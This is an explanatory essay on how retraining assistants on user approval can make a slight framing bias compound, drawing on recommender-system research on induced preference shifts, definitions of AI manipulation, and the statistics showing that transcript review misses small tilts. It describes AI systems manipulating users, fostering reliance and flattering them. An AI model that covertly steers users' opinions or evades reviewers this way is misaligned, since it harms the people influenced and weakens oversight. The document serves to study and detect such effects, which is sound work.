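Drift requires neither a long horizon nor a delayed reward. Suppose users rate the two versions of the wealth-tax answer separately, and give a thumbs-up to 52% of the revenue-first answers and 50% of the others. If the reward is the approval rate itself, the gap is 0.02. (It is smaller than the 0.08 that corresponds to a 52–48 split in head-to-head comparisons because the two scores use different scales.)

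For a given prompt, training with the usual penalty looks for the probabilities π(*y*) that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

where *r* is the reward, ρ the reference model and β the price of moving away from it. Now define a candidate solution by multiplying each old probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

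*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for *r* and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best choice is π\*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a similar proof. The result is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) explains that physicists know the same formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and that researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

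Each round thus multiplies the odds of the revenue-first answer by *e* to the power 0.02/β. With β at 0.1, that factor is about 1.22. If each round starts from the last model, an even split becomes 55% after one round, 73% after five and 88% after ten. Changing the assumptions gives quite different results:

| Share of answers that put revenue first | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
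|---|---|---|---|
| Each round starts from the last model, β = 0.1 | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| The same, with β = 0.5 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| The reference model stays fixed, β = 0.1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 10% evenly split outside text in each round, β = 0.1 | 54% | 67% | 75% |
| Approval gap widens as the answer spreads, β = 0.1 | 55% | 83% | 99% |

All of these figures assume that training reaches the optimum and that the reward model measures the two-point gap correctly, though its errors could easily exceed such a small gap. All but the last row also assume that users' approval rates stay the same.

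A fixed reference model stops the process after the first round, because every round then has the same solution. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on training image generators, likewise notes that repeatedly updating the reference, rather than fixing it, can let the tilt accumulate. But a fixed reference also limits how much the model can improve in ways the developer wants.

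Other rewards can counteract the gap. If a separate score for balance gives the other answer 0.02 more, it cancels the gap. A smaller advantage only slows the drift, and a larger one reverses it. The score would hold the split at a chosen level only if it depended on how common each version already was.

Outside text pulls the revenue-first share back toward an even split, and the pull strengthens as the share moves further away, but some slant remains. If 10% of what the model learns from in each round comes from an evenly split source, the share eventually settles at 79%. With 20% it settles at 67%, and with half at 55%.

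Compounding doesn't depend on this particular training method, either. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens when people choose their favourites among a model's outputs and the next model learns to imitate those choices. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per prompt, and a public dataset collects the ones users chose to enlarge. If people choose from very many candidates, each round of imitation multiplies an output's probability by an exponential of its reward. Ten rounds have the same effect as one round of RLHF with β at 0.1, and a hundred rounds the same as one with β at 0.01.

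With no outside data, the process ends with only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce. Mixing in real data limits how far the model moves, but average reward still rises above its starting level, much as the tax answer settles above 50%. Some "outside" data may not be independent, however. If people post the answers they like and developers later collect them from the web, part of the data that limits the model's movement comes from the model itself.

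### When users change too

The last row of the table assumes that users come to approve more of what they see more often, so the approval gap widens by one percentage point for every ten-point rise in the revenue-first share. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study this kind of loop in general in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their setup, users pick their favourite outputs, the next model imitates those outputs, and users' preferences then move partway towards the new model's average output.

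Without outside data, the loop can settle in many different states. In each, the model produces a single output and users' preferences have come to match it. An output with a large enough initial advantage becomes the only one produced, so the result can depend on the starting point. With enough outside data, the loop settles in the same state wherever it starts.

Wei and colleagues checked these results on image generators and on GPT-2, an early language model. They assume that users' preferences move, so the experiments don't show whether real people adapt, or how quickly. They also derive a bound on how strongly retraining responds to a change in the model. Taken at face value, it implies that outside data must make up more than five-sixths of each round, although less may be enough in practice.

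A user's interests can become extreme even if the recommender never learns anything. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a person whose interest in an item rises a little after a click and falls a little if the item appears and the person ignores it. Interest tends to grow in someone who starts slightly interested, because they click more often than not, and to shrink in someone who starts slightly uninterested, because they mostly ignore the item. Under mild conditions, if the item keeps appearing, interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began, which the researchers call degeneracy.

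In the simulations, a recommender that knew the user's current interests and always served the top five items produced degeneracy quickly. Learning algorithms that had to explore were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. The fastest was a recommender that chose the items whose appeal would grow most, a strategy that also maximized long-term engagement. The simulations thus include both drift, when the recommender followed current interests, and an incentive to influence users, which made the change faster.

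Jiang and colleagues recommend continually adding new items so that none appears indefinitely. That suits a video service better than an assistant, because an assistant writes a new answer each time, but a habit such as agreeing with the user or putting one side's case first can recur in millions of answers.

### What can steady repeated retraining

These models suggest that feedback loops keep intensifying unless something limits them. Work on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict, gives more reason for hope. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which helps cause the default. Predictions can also make themselves wrong, as when a hospital identifies a patient likely to be readmitted and gives the follow-up care that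 prevents it.

The usual response is to retrain on the new data and repeat. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper by Perdomo and colleagues that founded the field, showed that under certain conditions repeated retraining converges to a stable point, a model that already best fits the data it brings about. The standard guarantee of convergence requires the model's influence on the data to be small. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable point is the worst available model.

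Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also settle when the influence is strong. He gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. Watch time depends partly on quality and partly on the prediction, because the platform gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place. If *q* is quality and *f* the prediction, retraining gives

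$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a\,q + b\,f_t}{1+\delta}$$

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two influences and δ is a penalty on large predictions. Each round multiplies the remaining error by *b*/(1+δ). If the prediction has nine times the weight of quality, with *b* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.1, the predictions still converge to *q*, even without a penalty. If *b* is 2, they explode without a penalty, but a δ of 2 makes them settle in proportion to *q*. The videos then end up in the right order of quality, though the predictions are on the wrong scale.

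Convergence can be slow. With *b* at 0.9, about 35% of the initial error remains after ten rounds, and an assistant may go through only a few major releases a year. A correct ranking also depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. If a video of quality 1 has a *b* of 0.5 and another of quality 0.8 has a *b* of 0.7, the lower-quality video ends up with the higher prediction. Opinions that spread more easily than others could gain an undeserved lead in the same way.

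For an assistant, the larger problem is that Hardt's model counts as a signal any part of people's responses that does not depend on the system. Accuracy could be such a signal, but so could a steady liking for flattery. The assistant can also keep changing after the prediction has stabilized. The reward model's estimate of the approval gap between the two tax answers might settle at 0.02, and training on that estimate could still raise the revenue-first share every round.

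Hardt also applies the idea to language models trained on a mixture of fresh text and their own output. If 10% of the data in each round comes from a constant outside source, the model's distance from that source shrinks by 10% per round. It shrinks much more slowly if the developer also keeps all the old generated text. In this calculation, users don't select among the outputs. When they do, the model can settle at a distance from the source, as in the tax example.

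### Which mechanism fits today's assistants

In the training on user feedback that OpenAI and Meta have described, the reward mostly applies to one response at a time. Even the continuation signal that Meta used for its character models covered only the next ten minutes. Such training gives a model little incentive to change what someone will think next month. An incentive within a conversation is easier to imagine, because an early reply can affect how the user rates a later one.

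Drift fits these practices better. Meta's character models, for instance, picked up emojis from old conversations although no reward favoured emojis. A company that builds a new assistant from a freshly trained base model stops using the old assistant's weights, but it can still reuse the old ratings and conversations. How far a slant would accumulate depends on details that companies rarely publish, including whether they update the reference model, how much outside data they mix in, and what other rewards they use.

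An incentive to influence users is most likely to enter when developers choose which version to release. Week-long A/B tests that count return visits can favour a version that changes its users, as in the topic example. Such tests would do little to spread a slight political slant, but they could spread something like emotional reliance on the assistant if it develops within days and brings people back.

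Judging models by users' longer-term satisfaction would strengthen the incentive to change users. OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily after the GPT-4o episode. If it trained or selected models on users' satisfaction after three months, it would also reward any change in users that made them easier to satisfy by then.

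## Preference change in recommender research

In the topic example, each showing of B raised the user's chance of clicking by exactly 0.1. A real platform doesn't have such a number, only records of what it showed people and what they chose. Researchers who study recommender systems have tried to work out what they can learn from those records about changing tastes, and which changes a platform should avoid causing.

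### Forecasting a change of taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed a way for a platform to forecast, before releasing a new recommender, how that recommender would change its users' preferences.

Their model represents a person's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item as another list, *x*, of the same length. Engagement is the product of the two lists, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

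$$\hat{r}_t = u_t^{\top} x_t$$

Suppose the two positions stand for pop and free jazz, and a listener's preferences are (0.8, 0.2). A pure free-jazz track is (0, 1), so her engagement with it is 0.2. If her preferences later become (0.6, 0.7), her engagement with the same track rises to 0.7.

At each step the recommender shows a list of items and the user picks one, usually one that engages her more. Her preferences are part of a larger hidden state that changes after each list. The researchers don't assume they know how it changes, so they train a neural network on past lists and choices. The network estimates the user's next preferences, and an assumed rule turns these into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made. The training data don't include preferences, but the network has to track how they change in order to predict choices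 well.

To forecast the effect of an untried recommender, the researchers start with a user's real history and have the recommender pick a list. The network simulates the user's choice from that list, the researchers add the choice to the history, and the process repeats. Many such runs across many users show how the population's tastes might change.

The forecast depends on the assumed rule for how people choose. If people often click on things they dislike, the network will infer preferences they don't have. In the researchers' tests, a somewhat mistaken rule did little harm. The network must also handle histories that no earlier recommender would have produced, so data from many different recommenders helps.

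### Safe shifts and natural shifts

A developer who can forecast a preference change still has to judge whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues name "safe shifts", courses that preferences could take that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag any recommender that takes users far from them. This spares them from having to define bad changes. One safe shift is for preferences to stay as they began. The other is "natural preference shifts", which is how preferences would change if the recommender chose items at random.

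The distance between the two courses is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where π is the recommender under test, *x* with a π is an item that the user chooses under it, and the two versions of *u* are the preferences she develops under it and those she would have had on the safe course. In words, *D* is how much more the chosen items appeal to the person she became than to the person she would otherwise have been. If random recommendations would have left the listener at (0.8, 0.3), the free-jazz track adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the distance.

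Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who tended to adopt preferences that were easier to satisfy. They also made users more predictable in two regions of taste, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving users there. They compared recommenders that maximized only the next step's engagement with long-horizon recommenders, which have an incentive to influence users. The penalized versions were rewarded equally for engagement and for choosing items that suited the two safe courses.

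| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, valued by initial preferences | Same items, valued by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but from items that users would have found worthless by their initial preferences. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05. Some of that increase is to be expected, because the penalized recommender was trained on the same three quantities that make up the total. In this simulation, a recommender could serve all three sets of preferences with a moderate loss of engagement, but the total may not measure what is good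 for people.

These figures assume that the developer knows exactly how users' preferences change. When the researchers instead used the trained network to train and score the recommenders, the ranking was still correct, but the unpenalized long-horizon recommender received a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A developer could therefore use such a forecast to compare two recommenders, but using it to decide whether a recommender meets a fixed threshold would be risky.

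The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers chose a setting in which influencing users would benefit the recommender. They caution that real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which might take much more data to capture. This is a serious limitation for applying the method to AI assistants, because an answer about a wealth tax, for example, would change preferences mainly through such beliefs.

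### When liking something makes people like it more

Other researchers write down a rule for how tastes move and work out what follows. In the rule that Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study, people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If *p* is the person's preferences and *q* the recommended item, then

$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^{\top} q_t)\,q_t$$

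where η is how easily the person changes. The product of *p* and *q* is the person's liking for the item, on a scale from −1 to 1. After each step the model rescales *p* to a fixed length, so that only its direction matters.

If η is 0.1 and the recommender keeps showing the same item, a person whose liking starts at 0.1 reaches 0.25 after ten showings, 0.56 after twenty and 0.98 after forty. Someone who starts at −0.1 reaches −0.98 after forty, so two people who were almost indifferent develop opposite tastes after seeing the same item.

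If people work like this, a platform can please a user just by finding something she mildly likes and showing it repeatedly, so high ratings are poor evidence that it has found what suits her best. When a platform shows each person the closest available item, people's preferences also cluster around those items, and the finer differences between people disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse".

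Dean and Morgenstern then consider a recommender that aims to leave preferences where they started. Always showing the item closest to a person's taste fails, because it slowly pulls the person towards that item. A random mixture can work, since items on opposite sides of someone's taste pull in opposite directions. They prove that a suitable mixture keeps preferences near their starting point if the catalogue is varied enough and people become harder to change over time.

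Their rule leaves little room for acquired tastes. A listener who mildly dislikes free jazz will only dislike it more if she keeps hearing it. She can come to like it only if her reactions to other music move her tastes towards it, for example when she hears a similar style she already enjoys.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) adds a recommender that learns as the user changes. In the model, a user's reaction is always slightly stronger than the system predicts, in whichever direction she leans. The system updates its estimate and recommends accordingly, and her next reaction is again stronger than predicted. Her preferences stay constant only if she is completely indifferent, and any small leaning moves her further from indifference. The researchers prove that under mild conditions the system's estimate of her preferences grows at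 every step.

People may still take a long time to become extreme, because users in the model change most when they like something moderately and less once their opinion is firm. By the time the predicted chance of liking an item reaches 95%, the drift is less than a thousandth of its peak, so preferences might keep growing forever, but very slowly.

The researchers also ran a live test at Facebook, in which showing people less potentially objectionable video raised engagement by up to 2%. A platform may therefore be able to interrupt such a loop without losing engagement. But the test doesn't confirm that tastes had been drifting, because people may have disliked those videos all along.

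Dean and Morgenstern point out that people tire of recommendations that are too alike, which would weaken a preference instead of reinforcing it. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) draws on "mere exposure", the tendency to like things more after encountering them more often, but cautions that much of the evidence comes from meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who don't speak Japanese. Such evidence is a weak basis for predicting how someone will react to a tenth video about the same politician.

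### How the assumptions fare with real users

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against the simplest assumption about tastes, that they stay fixed. Paid online participants rated comics from five series on a nine-point scale. Two groups saw the same number of comics from each series, but in a different order. In less than half an hour, the groups' average ratings for one series differed by 0.57 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84). The researchers chose comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them, so the effect may be smaller for music or politics. The difference could also reflect passing boredom rather than a change in taste.

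More recently, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) modelled the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. Like the network Carroll and colleagues trained, the model estimates a person's current preferences from their history and uses them to predict the next choice. The researchers checked it against an experiment that randomly made some categories more or less prominent. Its predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with the experiment's results.

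This is good evidence that a platform can forecast choices under a different recommender, but much weaker evidence about changing tastes. Someone may have watched five thrillers because the first one gave her a taste for them, or because she has always liked thrillers. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating these explanations.

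In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) found that a model with fixed preferences could explain much of users' behavior on an Indian video platform. About two million users received randomly chosen posts, while six million kept the usual feed. In the fitted model, a 1% cut in exposure to hateful posts reduced the sharing of such posts by only 0.16%, which suggests that existing tastes mattered far more than exposure. But the model's good fit doesn't rule out slow changes in preferences, because the model assumes there are none and the main results cover only a month.

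A lasting change in behaviour can also come from the recommender alone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote a social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from that, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. Someone looking only at viewing records might conclude that the campaign had changed people's tastes, but the recommender may just have become better at matching them.

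Simulations can also fail at a more basic level, in their assumptions about how people behave. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) compared simulated listening by children with real listening over time and came to doubt those assumptions. A paper on music discovery, *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025), describes the evidence on loops that reinforce preferences as mixed and inconclusive.

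Real preferences seem to change, at least briefly, and histories help predict choices. But none of these studies confirms the self-reinforcing rules that the more worrying models rely on. For instance, Dean and Morgenstern's figure of 40 showings depends on a value of η that nobody has measured for political opinions.

### Compared with what?

Even a perfect measurement of someone's tastes would not show how much a recommender had changed them. Researchers also need a baseline to compare those tastes with. Initial preferences are the easiest baseline to use, but people change for many reasons, and this comparison attributes every change to the recommender.

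Natural preference shifts are meant to allow for such changes. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Since no such people exist, they use random recommendations as the comparison, which at least removes the influence of the recommender's objective.

Random recommendations aren't neutral, however. They reflect the catalogue, so if half of it is gambling streams, half of the "natural" feed will be too. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, random recommendations can even polarize people. The two researchers cite an earlier proof that when everyone sees the same random sequence of content, the population almost surely splits between two opposite poles. A recommender that kept people close to the path they would follow under random recommendations would still count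 as safe.

Another difficulty is that the realistic alternative to one recommender may be a different recommender. In Kalra's experiment, when the platform switched people to random posts, the time they spent on it fell by 35%, and the most affected users reported moving to other apps. Some researchers try to simulate having no recommender. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) includes a comparison in which people choose according to their own preferences without recommendations, but the modeller still has to decide what they would have found by themselves.

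The equivalent of a random recommender is hard to define for an assistant. A developer could use an earlier version of the assistant as the baseline, but this would miss any influence that both versions share. A comparison with people who don't use an assistant would be broader, but they may differ from users in many other ways.

### Which self should judge

Even if a platform could measure exactly how it had changed someone, it would still have to decide whose judgement of the change counts. In their 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions, Carroll and colleagues assign a separate reward function to each state of mind a person could be in, and compare eight ways of choosing among these functions.

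Suppose a platform can offer ten sessions of difficult music to a listener who learns to like it, or ten sessions of online gambling to a man who gets drawn into it. Each person would rate a session at −1 at first, but at +2 after four sessions. Doing without the activity always scores zero.

| Whose ratings count | Score for ten sessions | Should the platform offer them? |
|---|---|---|
| The self at the time of each session | −4 + 12 = 8 | Yes |
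| The final self | 20 | Yes |
| The initial self | −10 | No |
| The self that would have developed without the platform | −10, if nothing else changed the person | No |
| Every self, each with a veto | −10 for one, 20 for the other | No |

Each rule gives the same result for the music and the gambling because the numbers are the same. Judging by the person's final preferences would allow the gambling, while judging by the initial preferences would block it but also keep the listener from discovering music she might love.

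Serving a person's initial preferences isn't always the cautious choice, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that served his initial wishes would push him into that life and keep him in it, even though he was unhappy. If someone is already a committed gambler when the system first learns his preferences, serving those preferences would keep him gambling even if he later wanted to stop. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a person the system has changed may ask for more of the same.

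The most cautious of these rules gives every self a veto. It permits influence only if all the selves a person could become would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues point out that in many cases it permits only inaction. It would also rule out a demanding tutor whose student resents the lessons now but will be grateful later.

Current training methods already favour a person's preferences at some times over others, usually without anyone having chosen which to favour. A recommender that maximizes total clicks values each click by the person's preferences at the time. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to judging by the person's final preferences, since people rate a response after reading it. A response can therefore earn a higher rating by persuading its reader that it is good.

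### Preferences about preferences

The scores in the table leave out how people feel about their own tastes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system can't separate welcome changes in people's preferences from unwelcome ones without information about their meta-preferences, which are preferences about other preferences. Someone who enjoys gambling but wishes he didn't has what Ashton and Franklin call a "guilty pleasure". People can also wish they liked something they dislike, as one of the two researchers does with mushrooms.

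The simplest meta-preferences are enough to separate the two cases, because the listener wants the change and the gambler doesn't. People can also care about how a change happens. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls this a "preference-change preference" and distinguishes permissible changes from manipulation. The listener might welcome a series of well-chosen recordings but object if the app secretly made her pop songs sound worse.

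The original difficulty returns when meta-preferences change too. Suppose the listener was proud of hating free jazz and is now glad to have changed her mind, while the gambler now sees himself as a professional and likes being one. Both changes conflict with their earlier meta-preferences but fit their later ones. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a recommender could target those too.

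Some researchers suggest that a system could warn people how a recommendation might affect them, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. It could also tell users which preferences it has inferred, so that they can say whether they endorse them. These measures would give users more control, but they require the system to forecast its own influence, and the studies of real users don't yet show that it can.

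Another approach is to ask whether the person had a fair chance to find out what she likes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) treats each experience as data from which people estimate their own tastes. Varied experience lets them correct a mistaken estimate, while a narrow range can preserve the mistake, and a seller may profit from keeping the range narrow. On this view, a listener who has heard many kinds of difficult music and can still choose pop has probably learned something about her own tastes. A gambler who has mostly watched clips of other people's big wins has learned from a biased sample. The test is less useful for someone who knows the odds and still can't stop.

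*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes using meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do, rather than as a goal to maximize. The limits would cover how far the system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs, and whether it may set short-term wants against longer-term values. A user could then allow changes in her musical taste but none in her interest in betting. Political beliefs would be harder to protect. A user might ask an assistant not to change her views on a wealth tax and then ask how much money the tax would raise, and an accurate answer could change those views.

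## Influence that no single conversation reveals

If an assistant's answers about a wealth tax all leaned slightly the same way, they could shift opinion across a whole country, even if each answer was accurate, polite and easy to defend. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, which is a separate question from whether it matters morally.

### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition of manipulation might include:

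- **Incentive:** the system has an influence incentive, so changing people raises its score.
- **Intent:** the system's behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning towards some objective, and not as an accident.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change them.
- **Harm:** the person would have been better off, on balance, if the system had not acted.

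They don't combine incentive, intent, harm and covertness into a single definition, because each causes problems. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, and researchers disagree about how to measure intent in a program. Judging harm requires a baseline and a decision about which changes are bad. Covertness seems to them the most likely requirement. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't agree.

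Researchers disagree even about whether manipulation has to be covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a guilt trip can be manipulative although the victim sees it happening. The definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, while *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) judges only what a model writes and makes no claim about its intentions.

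In the tax example, an assistant comes to put revenue first in 52 out of 100 answers. This tilt reflects an incentive if A/B tests favoured a version that changed its users, but not if it came from drift.

Intent is harder to find. One test that Carroll and colleagues suggest is whether a system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain its influence on a person. If paragraph order stopped affecting what readers think, but they still liked to see revenue first, training would go on favouring that order, because it rewards approval whether or not the order influences anyone.

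This influence is almost unavoidably covert. A reader can see which argument comes first, but not that millions of other people tend to get the same order, or that user ratings are the reason. Strictly, though, the definition concerns what a system is trying to do, and when drift occurs, nothing is trying to change anyone. The harm to any one reader is close to zero, so if there is any harm, it is in the effect on the population.

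Most of these definitions therefore exclude an aggregate shift produced by individually defensible replies. The definition in Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) might include it. Klenk considers influence manipulative if it serves some goal and its method is not explained by an aim to show people the reasons they have. He discusses a politician who uses sound arguments only because she expects them to win votes. An assistant that orders its paragraphs according to what users approve of resembles her, even if both paragraphs contain good reasons. But so does an assistant that explains things clearly because users reward clarity. Klenk acknowledges that his definition could cover too much of what generative AI does.

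### Four kinds of aggregate shift

A population's opinions can change in their average, their spread, which groups hold which views, and their accuracy. Suppose a survey scores support for the tax from 0 to 100. Half the people score 40 and half score 60, and each half is split equally between towns and the countryside. Spread in the table is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average.

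| | Average | Spread | Gap between town and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone moves up by 2 | 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone moves 2 further from the middle | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| Half the opponents in towns become supporters, and half the supporters in the countryside become opponents | 50 | 10 | 10 |

An assistant that confirmed everyone's existing opinion could push opinions further apart without changing the average. Suppose half of people rate their support for a tax at 40 out of 100 and the other half at 60. If the first group heard slightly more against the tax and moved to 38, while the second heard slightly more for it and moved to 62, a survey that reported only average support would show no change. The shifts cancel exactly only because the groups are the same size. If 60% of people had started at 60 and the rest at 40, the average would have risen by 0.4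 points.

Accuracy applies only to beliefs with a right answer, such as how many billions the tax would raise. For those,

$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{average} - \text{truth})^2 + \text{spread}^2$$

Suppose half the people guess 40 billion, half guess 60 billion, and the truth is 50 billion. If confirming everyone's guess pushes the guesses out to 38 and 62 billion, the mean squared error rises from 100 to 144, although the average guess is still exactly right. If the truth is 60 billion, moving everyone's original guess up by 2 billion lowers the error from 200 to 164. With a truth of 50 billion, that shift would raise the error from 100 to 104, so the same change in the average can make a population better or worse informed.

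Agreeable assistants may not push people apart. In Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people made decisions after stating which way they leaned. The assistant gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version had a weaker effect but still didn't push them apart. These were single conversations, mostly about economic choices, so the study doesn't show what months of agreement would do.

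### Why reading transcripts would miss it

A reviewer checking a conversation for manipulation looks for recognizable tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives examples such as charming someone, exaggerating an option's advantages, or making someone feel guilty. Ordering paragraphs in a way that favors one view involves none of these tactics.

Counting such tactics may not reveal their effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model on 10,101 people and found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The researchers had told the model to promote one side, so the result concerns deliberate persuasion, but it suggests that a transcript is a poor guide to how a conversation affected the person.

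For a slight tilt, the more basic problem is sample size. The earlier rule of thumb, that a developer needs about 10,000 ratings of each framing to tell 52% approval from 50%, comes from a formula. It allows an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.52\times0.48+0.50\times0.50)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance.

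A reviewer who reads transcripts has far less to go on. Suppose the new model puts revenue first in 52% of its answers and the old one in 50%, and she reads 250 transcripts from each and counts. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{250}+\frac{0.50\times0.50}{250}} \approx 0.045$$

or about 4.5 percentage points, more than twice the tilt she is looking for. She would get a statistically significant result only about 7% of the time, hardly more often than if there were no tilt. In about a third of such reviews, the new model would appear to lean the other way. For an 80% chance of noticing, the tilt would have to be about 12.5 points.

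A program could count paragraph order in 10,000 transcripts, but only if somebody thought to count it. Training can favor one framing without anyone having thought to look for it, and without statistical confidence that users prefer it. With only 250 ratings of each framing, picking the one with more approval would select the better-liked framing about two times in three, which is enough to produce a trend over many such choices.

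A reviewer who compares each release only with the previous one can also miss a series of small changes. In the earlier calculation of drift, the revenue-first share rose from 50% to 73% over five rounds, but by no more than about five points in any one round. A five-point change is close to the reviewer's standard error. The 23-point difference between the first version and the sixth is about five times as large, so she would almost certainly see it if she had kept the old answers and knew what to count.

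### What Rose learned from blood pressure

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a similar problem in medicine. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) distinguished what causes individual cases of a disease from what makes the disease common. Blood pressure varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, but the whole London distribution was higher. Comparing Londoners with one another could explain why one man's blood pressure was higher than his neighbour's but miss why high blood pressure was common in London. Rose wrote that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers using the usual kinds of study would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

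If nearly everyone used assistants with the same bias, comparing users with one another would show who was most susceptible to it, but not how much it had shifted everyone's beliefs. Researchers would need a baseline from people who had used a different version of the assistant, or from an earlier time.

Rose also showed that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, but they had so many of the births that they accounted for about half the cases.

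Opinion can work similarly. Suppose support for the tax follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and everyone moves up by one point. Nobody would notice so small a change in their own view, but the share of people above 50 would rise from 50% to 51.6%. In an electorate of 50 million, that is 800,000 people, although all of them were already within a point of 50.

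This calculation assumes that everyone moves equally. *The Idea of Uniform Change* (Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian) questions that assumption in Rose's field. A one-point rise in the average could also come from 2% of people moving 50 points while the rest didn't move. Changes that large might well be visible in individual conversations, and a developer could then protect those users.

### Do imperceptible effects add up morally?

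In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because of its effects on people even if none of them could notice those effects. He imagines a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In "the Bad Old Days", each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim's machine. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks it absurd to conclude that these "Harmless Torturers" do nothing wrong.

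A company whose assistant gives each user hundreds of slightly slanted answers resembles a torturer in the Bad Old Days, because the whole effect on each user comes from one source. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, explains that such cases are easier to judge because critics can add up one agent's repeated acts and assess the total. Cases are harder to judge when many agents each contribute a little. Ten companies whose assistants all slanted their answers the same way would be closer to the Harmless Torturers.

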